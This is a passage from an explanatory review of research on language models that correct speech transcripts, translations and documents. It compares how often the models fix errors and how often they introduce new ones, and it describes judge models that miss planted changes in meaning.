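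Each joined compound also counts as a repaired word, so spelling conventions affect the repair figure. Kudryavtsev and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring compounds and hesitations in the scoring could reverse the result of this comparison.

### Different prompts and different models

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the audio, because the prompts differed as well. With the audio, Gemini had to transcribe the speech, using the existing text as a "hint" or a "phonetic guide" and giving priority to the audio. Without it, Gemini had to edit the text under stricter limits, which for the recogniser's output included not adding or deleting words. This ruled out repairs such as changing "see you soon" to "seizure", so some of the extra repair in cross-system correction probably came from the difference in prompts.

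The text-only editor had stricter limits, which should have made it do less damage, but it did more. However, telling a model to edit may lead it to make changes, whatever cautions come with the instruction. Wording alone can have a large effect. The fresh transcription that lowered the medical WER by 2.53 points differed from the original draft only in its prompt. Separating the two influences would require a test with matching prompts.

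Without the audio, Voxtral-Small-24B, an open-weight model that accepts audio, rarely made useful edits to its own drafts. Its fix-rate was 1.5% to 3.8%, compared with 24.2% to 27.8% for Gemini. With the audio, Voxtral repaired more errors in all six comparisons. It also did less damage on medical dictation in both settings, but more in three of the other four comparisons.

Even with the recording, OpenAI's GPT Audio raised the WER on two of the three sets by 8.82 and 8.54 points when it corrected the recogniser's output, with break-rates of 21.3% and 31.4%. Editors therefore don't always use the audio well, and it may reduce damage only in models that, like Gemini, change too much without it.

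### The break-even point

Break-rates and fix-rates make it possible to estimate how inaccurate a set of transcripts must be before editing all of them is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of transcripts with errors, *b* the break-rate and *f* the fix-rate. Editing improves a share *p* × *f* of all transcripts and breaks a share (1 − *p*) × *b*. It therefore improves more transcripts than it breaks when:

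p × f > (1 − p) × b, or p > b ÷ (b + f)

For Gemini's text-only self-correction, *f* was around 26%. At the lowest break-rate, 12.8%, editing does more good than harm only if more than 33% of the drafts contain errors. At the highest, 31.9%, the threshold is 55%. On the synthetic recordings, only 21% of the drafts contained errors, and editing more than doubled the WER.

The study gives no fix-rates for editing with audio. Even if the fix-rate were half as high, at 13%, break-rates of 1.0% to 2.6% would put the threshold between 7% and 17%.

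This illustrative arithmetic weighs all errors equally, so making a correct drug name wrong counts as much as removing one small error from a transcript that has ten. If the harm from breaking a correct transcript is three times the benefit of improving a faulty one, the lower threshold rises from 33% to 60%.

The formula also leaves out faulty transcripts that editing makes worse. Subtracting their share from *f* raises the threshold. If an editor worsened 10% of the faulty transcripts, the range of 33% to 55% would become 44% to 67%.

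*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses a similar pair of rates for language models that revise their own answers. It also describes work by Liu and Meng, who independently defined the same rates and used them to model repeated revision. If the rates stayed constant and every fix removed all the errors in a transcript, repeated editing would move the share of faulty transcripts towards *b* ÷ (*b* + *f*), so a set that started with a smaller share would become less accurate with every pass.

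### Trained editors and N-best lists

Editors that receive several candidate transcripts have produced some of the best results. *HyPoradise* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 334,000 lists of five candidates, each list paired with a correct transcript. On audiobook recordings, when the top candidate had a wrong word, the second had the right one 34% of the time.

The researchers then trained language models, including the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, to produce the correct transcript from such a list. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested MiniMax-M3, a much larger model with about 428 billion parameters, on the same benchmark. In the results below, MiniMax-M3 had no special training and was given no examples. The starting error rates differ between the studies, so it is more useful to compare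 each study's error rates before and after editing.

| Recordings | Trained LLaMA (2023) | Untrained MiniMax-M3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | 1.8% → 1.7% | 1.8% → 2.4% |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 3.7% → 3.8% | 3.7% → 4.1% |
| TED talks | 8.5% → 4.6% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Business news | 4.5% → 2.2% | 4.9% → 5.8% |
| Air-travel queries | 8.3% → 1.9% | 7.9% → 6.3% |
| Speech in noisy places | 11.1% → 6.6% | 9.9% → 9.7% |
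| BBC programmes | 10.1% → 8.8% | 11.7% → 11.1% |
| Accented English | 14.8% → 11.0% | 15.4% → 13.1% |
| Interviews in African American English | 21.4% → 19.2% | 25.6% → 25.1% |

The trained editor made large improvements on several sets. On air-travel queries, its error rate was 1.9%, lower than the 5.2% that choosing the best candidate every time would have given. Part of its advantage probably came from learning the transcription conventions of each set's references. Yang and colleagues note, for example, that the air-travel references use "u s air" where recognisers produce "us air".

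The audiobook transcripts left little room for improvement, and the trained editor sometimes damaged correct ones. It changed the surname "ward" to "warde", a spelling from another candidate transcript. It also dropped the first word of "Think he really needs it he pursued". Chen and colleagues attribute the omission to the rarity of "think" at the start of a sentence, and suggest giving editors acoustic information to prevent over-correction.

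Results in 2023 were weaker without training. GPT-3.5 lowered the WER by less than 9% of its starting value on ten of eleven test sets and raised it slightly on the other. Giving it ten examples from the same kind of recording increased the reduction to between about 10% and 21%. The model could also supply names missing from the list. For example, it corrected "xinnepec" to Sinopec, the Chinese oil company. LLaMA without training gave no improvement on two test sets and unstable results on the others.

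Three years later, the untrained MiniMax-M3 raised the WER on all four sets where the recogniser's own WER was below 5%, and lowered it on all five where it was above 7%. On business news, 64% of the model's word edits turned a correct word into an error. When the model was also given a file of learned rules, most of them instructions to leave words unchanged, the share fell to 35%.

Some of that damage is harmless, such as a different way of writing numbers. Yang and colleagues used a model that compares the meanings of sentences to estimate that between 53% and 68% of the remaining error in four sets left the meaning intact. But measures of this kind can miss serious differences. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) reports that a different similarity score gave 0.87 to "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline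 is not flexible".

A high starting error rate also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The WER for the interviews fell by only half a percentage point from 25.6%, and in one set of noisy recordings it rose from 14.5% to 14.8%. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the starting WER and how much of the gap to the best candidate their rule-guided editor closed, but the rounded figures they list for the nine sets give a correlation of only about 0.18.

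The boundary also depends on which model does the editing. On samples of 100 recordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the rules slightly lowered the error rate on both audiobook sets, from 1.9% to 1.7% and from 4.8% to 4.3%.

### New evidence from West Frisian

The Frisian study by Hao and colleagues is the strongest recent example of a general-purpose model improving transcripts without the audio or special training. Much of the public Frisian collection comes from Wikipedia, which GPT-5.1 may have seen in training, so the researchers made new recordings of 203 sentences to test whether the model had memorised the answers. They took 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic version online, and a native speaker wrote the other 100. Four men read them in a quiet laboratory.

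GPT-5.1 was about equally reliable on both collections. On the public collection, it corrected 1,751 errors and introduced 422, so 81% of these edits were correct. On the new collection, it corrected 1,129 and introduced 222, so 84% were correct. It found a little under half of the errors in each. If memorisation explained the result, the model's performance should have dropped on the new sentences.

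The new recordings came from only four speakers, all reading prepared text, so they provide little evidence about editing Frisian conversation. The benefit also depended on the model. The much smaller Qwen3-8B raised the WER on the public collection from 13.5% to at least 13.8%. After training on Frisian transcripts, it lowered the rate to 13.4% at best and left 97.3% of sentences unchanged.

GPT-5.1 had advantages over a typical text-only editor. It received five candidate transcripts for each sentence, and the recogniser was trained on only 5.5 hours of Frisian recordings, so GPT-5.1 had probably learned much about the language that the recogniser hadn't. The recogniser's transcripts also contained many errors to correct and relatively few error-free sentences that editing could damage.

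### Medical speech and different recognisers

The recogniser's accuracy also mattered in a study of doctors and patients with different accents. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) used 191 simulated consultations: 25 from Nigeria, 57 from the UK and 109 from the US. Language models edited the transcripts in ten-line segments, without the audio. The table shows the WER before and after editing by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

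| Recogniser | Nigeria | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.3% → 8.5% |

Editing improved the two weakest recognisers' transcripts in all three countries and made the two strongest recognisers' transcripts worse. Adedeji and colleagues note that Gemini worsened its own transcripts but improved most of those from Soniox, and they suggest combining models with complementary strengths. But Gemini also worsened every set of transcripts from Amazon, an independent system, so using a different recogniser was not enough to ensure that editing helped.

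Editing did not always help when the original WER was high. It raised Amazon's 14.2% in Nigeria by four points but lowered Azure's 14.3% in the US by almost six. Averages can also hide a few very bad results. After Gemini edited its own US transcripts, the reported spread in WER between consultations rose from 2.3 to 9.1 points, which suggests that editing made some of them much worse.

Most mistakes in medical terms involved fewer than five characters. When Gemini edited Canary's transcripts, it corrected about two thirds of these small mistakes, such as "fexifenadine" for the allergy drug fexofenadine. It struggled when the wrong wording was plausible, as with "really eased" and "relieved", or when the recogniser had confused quite different drugs, such as metformin and warfarin. It also introduced some new mistakes, including 12 more inserted drug names than in the original transcripts.

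A recogniser can therefore leave an editor many errors with few clues for correcting them. A non-word such as "fexifenadine" is a visible error and resembles the correct word, "fexofenadine". But if a recogniser writes one real drug name in place of another, a text-only editor may have only the rest of the conversation to help it find and correct the error.

### What the editor can add

Older tests on single transcripts also gave mixed results. *Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models into Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2023) found that all three versions of GPT-3.5 it tested raised the WER. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found significant improvements when the starting WER was high.

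Phukon and colleagues compared recognisers with similar error rates on 1,441 samples of dysarthric speech (speech affected by weak or poorly controlled muscles). Most samples were shorter than ten words. One recogniser, a wav2vec model, had extra training on dysarthric speech. GPT-4's edits lowered its average WER from 31.1% to 24.3%, but raised Whisper's from 34.7% to 41.0%.

The wav2vec system tended to write something that sounded like the right words, even if it made little sense, while Whisper's transcripts were closer to the intended meaning but less close in sound. This difference fits the problem of using a prior twice. Whisper's output already reflects strong expectations about language, so GPT-4 had less to add by applying them again than it did with the wav2vec output. The Frisian recogniser also belonged to the wav2vec family.

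However, closeness in sound can be only a small part of the explanation, because its correlation with the improvement from editing was just 0.08 across individual transcripts. Much of the harm to Whisper's transcripts came from extreme failures. When GPT-4 improved a transcript, it usually made small changes, but when it made one worse, it often wrote a long passage with little connection to the input. For "open Duolingo", the recogniser wrote "open gulamnba", and GPT-4 returned that phrase followed by "corrected text open gym NBA". A newer model might avoid such failures. Keeping only the edits that improved Whisper's transcripts lowered the WER to 29.3%, but a working pipeline has no reference transcript to identify those edits.

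Training can teach an editor a speech recogniser's habits, including which words the recogniser tends to confuse. In *Denoising LM*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple (2024) converted a large collection of text into synthetic speech, ran the audio through a recogniser, and trained an editor to turn the output back into the original text. This gave the editor information about how often the recogniser confuses particular words, which a general-purpose model usually lacks.

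The trained editor improved even very accurate transcripts, using only a single candidate. On two sets of audiobook recordings, it lowered the word error rate from 2.2% to 2.0% and from 5.3% to 4.1%. The rates fell further, to 1.6% and 3.6%, when the editor generated several corrections and the recogniser scored how well each fitted the audio. According to Kudryavtsev and colleagues, Gu and colleagues also found that every general-purpose language model they tested made the recogniser's transcripts worse.

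## Experiments on translations

A model that corrects a translation usually receives the original text, so it can check the draft's meaning. In experiments, models have still rewritten good drafts or missed errors in poor ones. Which problem appears depends on the model, its training and the drafts, and partly on how researchers count edits.

### Rewriting human drafts

In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had language models post-edit professional translations of 960 English passages from news, fiction, social media and speech. For each of 54 target languages and regional varieties, the collection contains a first human translation and the version a human post-editor approved, so the researchers could compare human and machine editing of the same drafts.

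The six models came from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each received the English passage, the first translation and the rest of the document in both languages, and was instructed to post-edit the translation "if necessary to improve its quality".

The human post-editors changed 52.2% of the drafts that passed a quality filter, and the models changed 87% to 99% of them. The paper also gives a human rate of 42.8% for all drafts. The two human rates are inconsistent, because they imply that the whole collection had fewer changed drafts than the filtered part of it. With either rate, the models changed a far larger share of drafts than people did.

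These figures count every draft an editor changed, even if it only moved a comma or improved the translation, so they are higher than the share of drafts the editors made worse. On MetricX-24, an automatic error score from 0 (best) to 25, the human drafts averaged 3.0. The larger Gemma model, with its reasoning mode on, improved this to 2.8. The Qwen models worsened it to between 3.3 and 3.5, and the Olmo models to between 5.1 and 5.7.

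The comparison favours leaving drafts alone, because the reference was the version the human post-editor approved, which was identical to the draft wherever that person had changed nothing. Gemma improved the drafts despite this bias, and the bias may explain part of the Qwen models' losses.

### Measuring literalness

Marmonier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether translations become less literal as people or models revise them, as some translation scholars believe. They measured literalness with an index that combines six comparisons between the source and the translation. Two compare the order of the parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words. A third measures how many words a program can match across the two languages. Two more compare the meanings of the matched words, one with an adjustment for unmatched words and one without. The last compares the meanings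 of the two passages as a whole.

The researchers rescaled each result, xᵢ, to run from 0 to 1 within each language pair, and added them with weights wᵢ:

literalness = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(hᵢ ÷ 0.5) ÷ Σ exp(hⱼ ÷ 0.5)

Here hᵢ is the measure's success rate on a test with English idioms, meaning how often it scored a word-for-word translation higher than an idiomatic one. The literal French version of "I have other fish to fry", for example, was *J'ai d'autres poissons à frire*. Success rates ran from 73% to 99%, which gives weights of about 0.12 to 0.20, so no single measure dominates. The measures agreed less well with human judgements of literalness, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.59 on 436 pairs of French translations.

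The most heavily weighted parts of the index compare meanings, so a translation that departs from the source's meaning also scores as less literal. The quality filter removes the worst cases, but the index can't distinguish a free translation from a slightly wrong one.

Human post-editors were slightly more likely to change a draft if it was literal, with a correlation of +0.03. Every model was less likely to change a literal draft, with correlations of −0.07 to −0.10. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that models tend to leave overly literal drafts alone and change freer ones, the opposite of what people do. But the effects are tiny. Literalness accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in whether people changed a draft, and roughly 0.5% to 1.1% for models. The models also changed nearly every draft, so their result depends on the few they left alone.

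When they changed a draft, most models moved away from literal wording more often than towards it. With reasoning on, the larger Gemma model made 45.1% of the drafts it changed less literal and 39.9% more literal. Human post-editors made 44.2% of theirs less literal and 29.1% more literal, and a larger share of their edits had almost no effect on the index.

The models also made their own translations freer when they revised them repeatedly. By the fifth version, the larger Gemma model's literalness score had fallen to 0.53, below the 0.58 of the first human translations, and its error score had risen from 3.5 to 4.1. This comparison is rough because the model didn't write five versions of every passage.

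Revision may help fluency more than accuracy in general. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found that when language models revised literary translations, they mainly improved fluency, with smaller gains in style and terminology. Accuracy improved less, and less consistently. Under the accuracy–naturalness theorem, however, accuracy and naturalness can both improve if the draft falls short of the theorem's limit.

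### Human rankings and longer context

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, had models post-edit English–Korean drafts from the collection that Marmonier and colleagues used, then asked professional translators which versions they preferred. The models received either a single segment and its draft, or those plus the whole document in both languages. The prompt asked for a fluent, natural and faithful translation and included one worked example.

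Three translators then ranked five versions of 886 segments. This part of the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Model's edit, with the whole document | 2.22 |
| Model's edit, segment only | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Separate human reference | 3.32 |
| Unedited draft | 4.49 |

Kim and Kim describe this as near parity with human post-editing. By their threshold for a significant difference, 0.19, giving the model the whole document brought no significant gain over giving it the segment alone, but its edits with the document ranked significantly ahead of the human ones. Kim and Kim call the drafts machine translations in their methods but "Human Translation" in their results, so it is unclear what the model was correcting.

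A ranking records overall preference, so it doesn't show whether the translators preferred accuracy or smoother Korean. The extra context also raised the average combined length of input and output from 284 tokens per segment to about 15,700.

Sometimes the context did help. For "What did you plan on using this time?", the edit made without context meant "What were you planning to do this time?" The edit made with context was more casual and restored the verb "use". Kim and Kim present this as a change of style, but it also brought the translation closer to the source.

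In other cases, having the document as context led the model to add content that was not in the text it was translating. It turned the headline "A final push for female equality" into two long sentences about the World Bank's plans for women's rights and economic opportunities by 2030, using material from elsewhere in the article. The Korean was fluent and still scored about 0.78 on COMET, an automatic metric.

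That example weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that most of the edits were paraphrases. Kim and Kim infer this because adding context changed many words but often barely moved COMET, which they use as a measure of meaning. If COMET can miss two invented sentences, a stable score is poor evidence that the meaning survived. Their finding that automatic scores missed much of what the translators valued is more secure. The translators ranked the model's segment-only edits about two places above the drafts, but COMET, measured against the human post-edits, rose only from 0.85 to 0.87.

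### One sentence, two edits

Metrics that count matching words can be even more misleading. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a word, or moves a phrase. Lower scores are better.

In an invented example, the German source is *Der Arzt riet ihr, das Medikament nicht vor dem Essen einzunehmen*. The 11-word human reference is "The doctor advised her not to take the medicine before eating." The draft is accurate but ends clumsily, and two editors revise it.

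| Version | Text | TER | What a human annotator would mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The doctor advised her not to take the medicine before the food. | 2/11 = 18% | A minor fluency error |
| First edit | The doctor advised her against taking the medicine before meals. | 4/11 = 36% | No error |
| Second edit | The doctor advised her to take the medicine before eating. | 1/11 = 9% | A serious accuracy error |

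The first edit improves the English and keeps the meaning, but it doubles the TER because it uses different words from the reference. The second edit gives the patient the opposite advice, yet it has the best TER of the three because it differs from the reference only in lacking the word "not". An annotator who reads German would reject it immediately, but the error can't be detected from the English alone.

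The same thing can happen when the reference is a human post-edit of the draft. Wherever the post-editor kept the draft's wording, any other phrasing counts as an error, even if it is equally good.

### Fewer edits than professional linguists

Models sometimes edit no more than people do. *LangMark* (2025) is a collection of 206,983 English segments with machine translations into seven languages and corrections by professional linguists. The texts are marketing documents from the software company Smartsheet, and the draft translations came from a system tailored to that company. These drafts were much closer to the linguists' versions than drafts from Google, DeepL, Microsoft or Amazon.

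Eight language models post-edited a test set of translations. For each segment, they received 20 similar English segments with the linguists' final translations. The prompt stated that the draft might need no changes. Every model made fewer edits than the linguists.

The paper also measured how well the models chose which segments to change. Recall was the share of segments the linguists changed that the model also changed. Precision was the share of segments the model changed that the linguists had also changed. Neither measures whether the model made the right correction. Cautious models, with high precision and low recall, generally had the best scores for the final text.

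GPT-4o, for example, raised the drafts' scores on chrF, a measure of character overlap, in six of the seven languages. The largest gain was in Japanese, from 70.2 to 73.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the segments that needed work but also changed many that didn't, and it lowered the score in all seven languages. In Italian, its edits reduced the score from 89.6 to 85.1. When drafts are already this close to the reference, edits can raise chrF only a little but can lower it a lot.

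### Copying drafts that need correction

A clearer case of too little editing comes from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka with few resources for training language technology. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on professional corrections of Google Translate's output. On literary texts, the trained model made the drafts slightly worse, raising TER from 25.0% to 25.9%.

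The researchers examined what the model did with 200 drafts that human editors had changed. It copied 71.5% of them exactly, and only 4.0% of its outputs matched the human correction. Exact matching is a strict test because good editors often choose different words, but the model's edits also did badly on average, raising TER by 6.3 points on the sentences it changed across the full literary test set.

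A poor score alone doesn't show whether such a model has learned any useful corrections. To find out, Wijesiri and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the draft. As the model chooses each word or piece of a word, y, the program adjusts its probability:

adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−λd)

The value of d is 0 if y appears in the nearby part of the draft and 1 if it doesn't. When λ is 0, the model edits freely. When λ is 2, new words keep only about 14% of their original weight relative to the draft's own words, so the model must give a new word a much higher probability to choose it over one from the draft. A very high λ forces the model to copy from the draft.

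On the literary texts, TER fell as the penalty λ rose, then levelled off at the 25.0% of the unedited drafts, so the model could do no better than copy. If some of its edits had been useful, TER should have been lowest at a moderate penalty, which suppresses weak edits and keeps strong ones. This happened with a set of poor drafts from a weaker translation system. Their TER was 59.2% before editing, 57.2% with free editing, 55.2% with λ at 2, and 58.6% with λ at 5.

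The researchers also tried reducing the penalty wherever the model was confident. This worked less well than a fixed penalty, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether an edit was good. On the literary texts, the model gave its correct edits an average probability of 0.81 and its unnecessary ones 0.80. When it copied a word that needed changing, the average was 0.95, the same as when it copied correctly.

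Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the model failed because its training examples were inconsistent, with human editors correcting similar passages in conflicting ways. They think this mattered more than stylistic editing itself. About half of the literary edits were optional changes of style, but the share was nearly the same for the Wikipedia texts, where the model's edits helped. Removing the stylistic examples and retraining didn't solve the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

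### Why some models edit too much and others too little

The results differ partly because Marmonier and colleagues counted changed passages, while *LangMark* counted individual edits. Suppose a person changes 50 of 100 passages and makes ten edits in each, while a model changes 95 and makes three edits in each. The model has changed almost twice as many passages but has made 285 edits, compared with the person's 500.

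Counting can't explain everything, because the Sinhala study found both problems. The study also tested GPT-5.2, a much larger model with no special training for the task, on 200 literary sentences. When first asked whether each draft contained a genuine error, GPT-5.2 chose to edit 192 of the 200, including 48 of the 54 that human editors had left unchanged. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 was instructed to copy correct drafts exactly, avoid changes of style and make as few edits as possible, but TER still rose from 28.8% to 37.5%. Some of that increase may be harmless paraphrase, but the trained model and the general-purpose one behaved in opposite ways.

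Training is a likely reason. Most words in a post-edited draft stay the same, so a model trained on such examples can often predict the right word by copying. A general-purpose model hasn't learned to copy in this way, and the request to edit may prompt changes, as with transcripts. Examples can help. GPT-5.2's TER fell to 34.9% when the researchers showed it five examples, including two of unchanged drafts. Other systems direct the editor to particular errors. *North Small Translate* uses marked spans, and *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) uses a diagnosis and an instruction not to paraphrase unaffected text.

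Draft quality also affects the result, as it did for transcripts, but doesn't determine it alone. English–Marathi drafts had about the same TER as the Sinhala literary ones, and the same small model improved the Marathi drafts after training on Marathi corrections.

Results also depend on the target language. With reasoning on, the larger Gemma 4 model improved the error score of the human drafts from 3.7 to 2.4 in French but worsened it from 2.7 to 3.4 in Zulu. A model that knows a language poorly may be unable to make good use of the source text, even when it is provided.

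Some corrections require information that the source text doesn't contain. The linguists who worked on *LangMark* had glossaries, style guides and lists of terms to leave untranslated, while the models had only the 20 example pairs. In one segment, GPT-4o replaced *pannelli di controllo*, the Italian for "control panels", with *dashboard*. Both are possible translations of the English "dashboards", and an editor must know which term the client uses to choose between them.

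## Experiments on documents and on the judges that check edits

When a model edits a finished document, the document itself is the source evidence, so anything the user didn't ask to change should keep its meaning. In experiments from 2026, models often altered such content, and other models that compared the edited text with the original often approved the changes.

### Making an edit and then undoing it

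Researchers normally score an edited document by comparing it with a correct version, which is expensive to prepare for every task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using only reversible edits. In one example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

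For a document s, the score for one round trip is:

score = similarity(s, U(E(s)))

Here E is the model's attempt at the edit and U is its attempt to undo it. The full test chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit starts from the previous result, so errors carry over, and the model never gets the original back to check against.

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, subtitling, crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. A separate program for each kind of work extracts the content and compares it with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

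Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows how similar the documents remained to the originals, as a percentage, for five of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

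The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Such figures date quickly, since the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart. Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

An individual document's score usually fell in a few large drops, although the averages suggest a slow decline. Round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more accounted for at least 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. Someone who found the first few edits accurate could easily miss a later one that caused a large drop.

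Losses were larger when the edits varied. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, but at 66.9% when it cycled through different edits. Losses were also larger in longer documents. In five fields where the researchers could shorten the documents, GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on those of about 10,000.

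### From missing content to altered content

Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from content that was present but wrong. They counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries, and calculated:

coverage = items in the result ÷ items in the original, up to a maximum of 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

alteration = coverage − score

Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients before editing and nine after, and its similarity score is 0.6. Coverage is 0.9, so deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 points lost and alteration for the other 0.3.

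In the 38 fields where such counts made sense, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the loss came from altered content, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

Alteration makes up most of the stronger model's losses because it deletes far less than the weaker model and alters roughly as much. If the same shares applied to the full results, GPT-4o would have lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to alteration, while Claude Opus 4.6 would have lost about 7 to deletion and 20 to alteration.

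Counting items can also confuse deletion with alteration. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the number of items stays the same, so the whole loss looks like alteration. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, the contrast was smaller, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

### How far the document results apply

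In the main experiment, models wrote out the whole document again for every edit, so they could change passages unrelated to the request. Tools that change only the relevant lines might prevent this. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, but all four did worse with them, by about six points on average. Even GPT-5.4, which used code more than the others, still wrote out files itself instead of editing them with code in about half of its edits.

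Microsoft, where the researchers work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and its tools as simplified. Microsoft argues that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of such systems. Software can make a large difference to document work. In *DocOps* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed between 13.8% and 67.1% of document tasks, depending on the software it worked through. But that benchmark measured whether the model completed the task, not whether it left everything else alone.

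DELEGATE-52's tasks also require substantial reorganisation, so its losses don't show how much damage a light correction would do. Its scores may be too generous, though, because in about one step in six the model carried out only part of the requested edit, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo.

### Grammar edits to student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. University students wrote the 86 essays, which argued for or against self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise.

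The researchers gave the models five prompts, which asked for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay or an expansion of its ideas. They ran each prompt with and without the expert's comments.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning with embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers. The numbers give the text a position in a mathematical space, where texts with similar content are close together. They reduced these positions to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' general revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards an area that contained no student essays.

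The models' general revisions also changed word use more than most students' revisions did. The researchers compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their vocabularies diverge. Most students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions with the expert's comments. General revisions by the three models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, as the models replaced personal accounts with impersonal argument.

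Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly change meaning even when the prompt asks only for grammar edits. In one of their examples, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude 3.5 Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is the opposite claim and no longer supports the student's conclusion.

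The measurements are less clear. With one embedding model, grammar edits made without the expert's comments shifted the essays' embeddings by only 0.010 to 0.013. When the prompt included the comments, the shifts for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about three times as large, at 0.042 and 0.033. But the comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request for grammar edits. Some of the extra change may have come from the models following the expert's advice.

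The "minimal" prompt has a similar problem, because it told the model to "rewrite" the essay at a similar length. With a second embedding model and without the expert's comments, this prompt moved the essays by 0.240 for GPT-5 mini and 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while grammar edits moved them by 0.051 and 0.039. The models therefore edited much more lightly when asked for grammar edits.

A small shift in embeddings doesn't prove that an edit was faithful, because embeddings, like the similarity scores used on transcripts, may barely change when a claim is reversed. Embeddings also reflect style, so a large shift can come partly from more formal wording. The study gives good evidence that general revision by models makes different writers' prose more similar. It also shows that grammar edits can seriously change meaning, but not how often they do.

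### Judges that miss a changed word

One possible safeguard is a second model, or judge, that compares the edited text with the original and rejects the edit if the meaning has changed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested whether such judges detect a small change when the surrounding text has also changed.

The test used 80 short passages on different topics. Kaliutau planted one change in each passage, making a claim stronger or broader or otherwise altering what it committed the writer to. Forty changes affected modality (how possible or necessary something is), such as "may" becoming "will". Another 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent".

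Four models then judged each altered passage against the full original under three conditions:

- In the bare condition, the planted change was the only difference.
- In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B had reworded every other sentence and copied the altered one exactly.
- In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites but had more detailed instructions.

The correct verdict was always to reject. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved, with failed responses left out.

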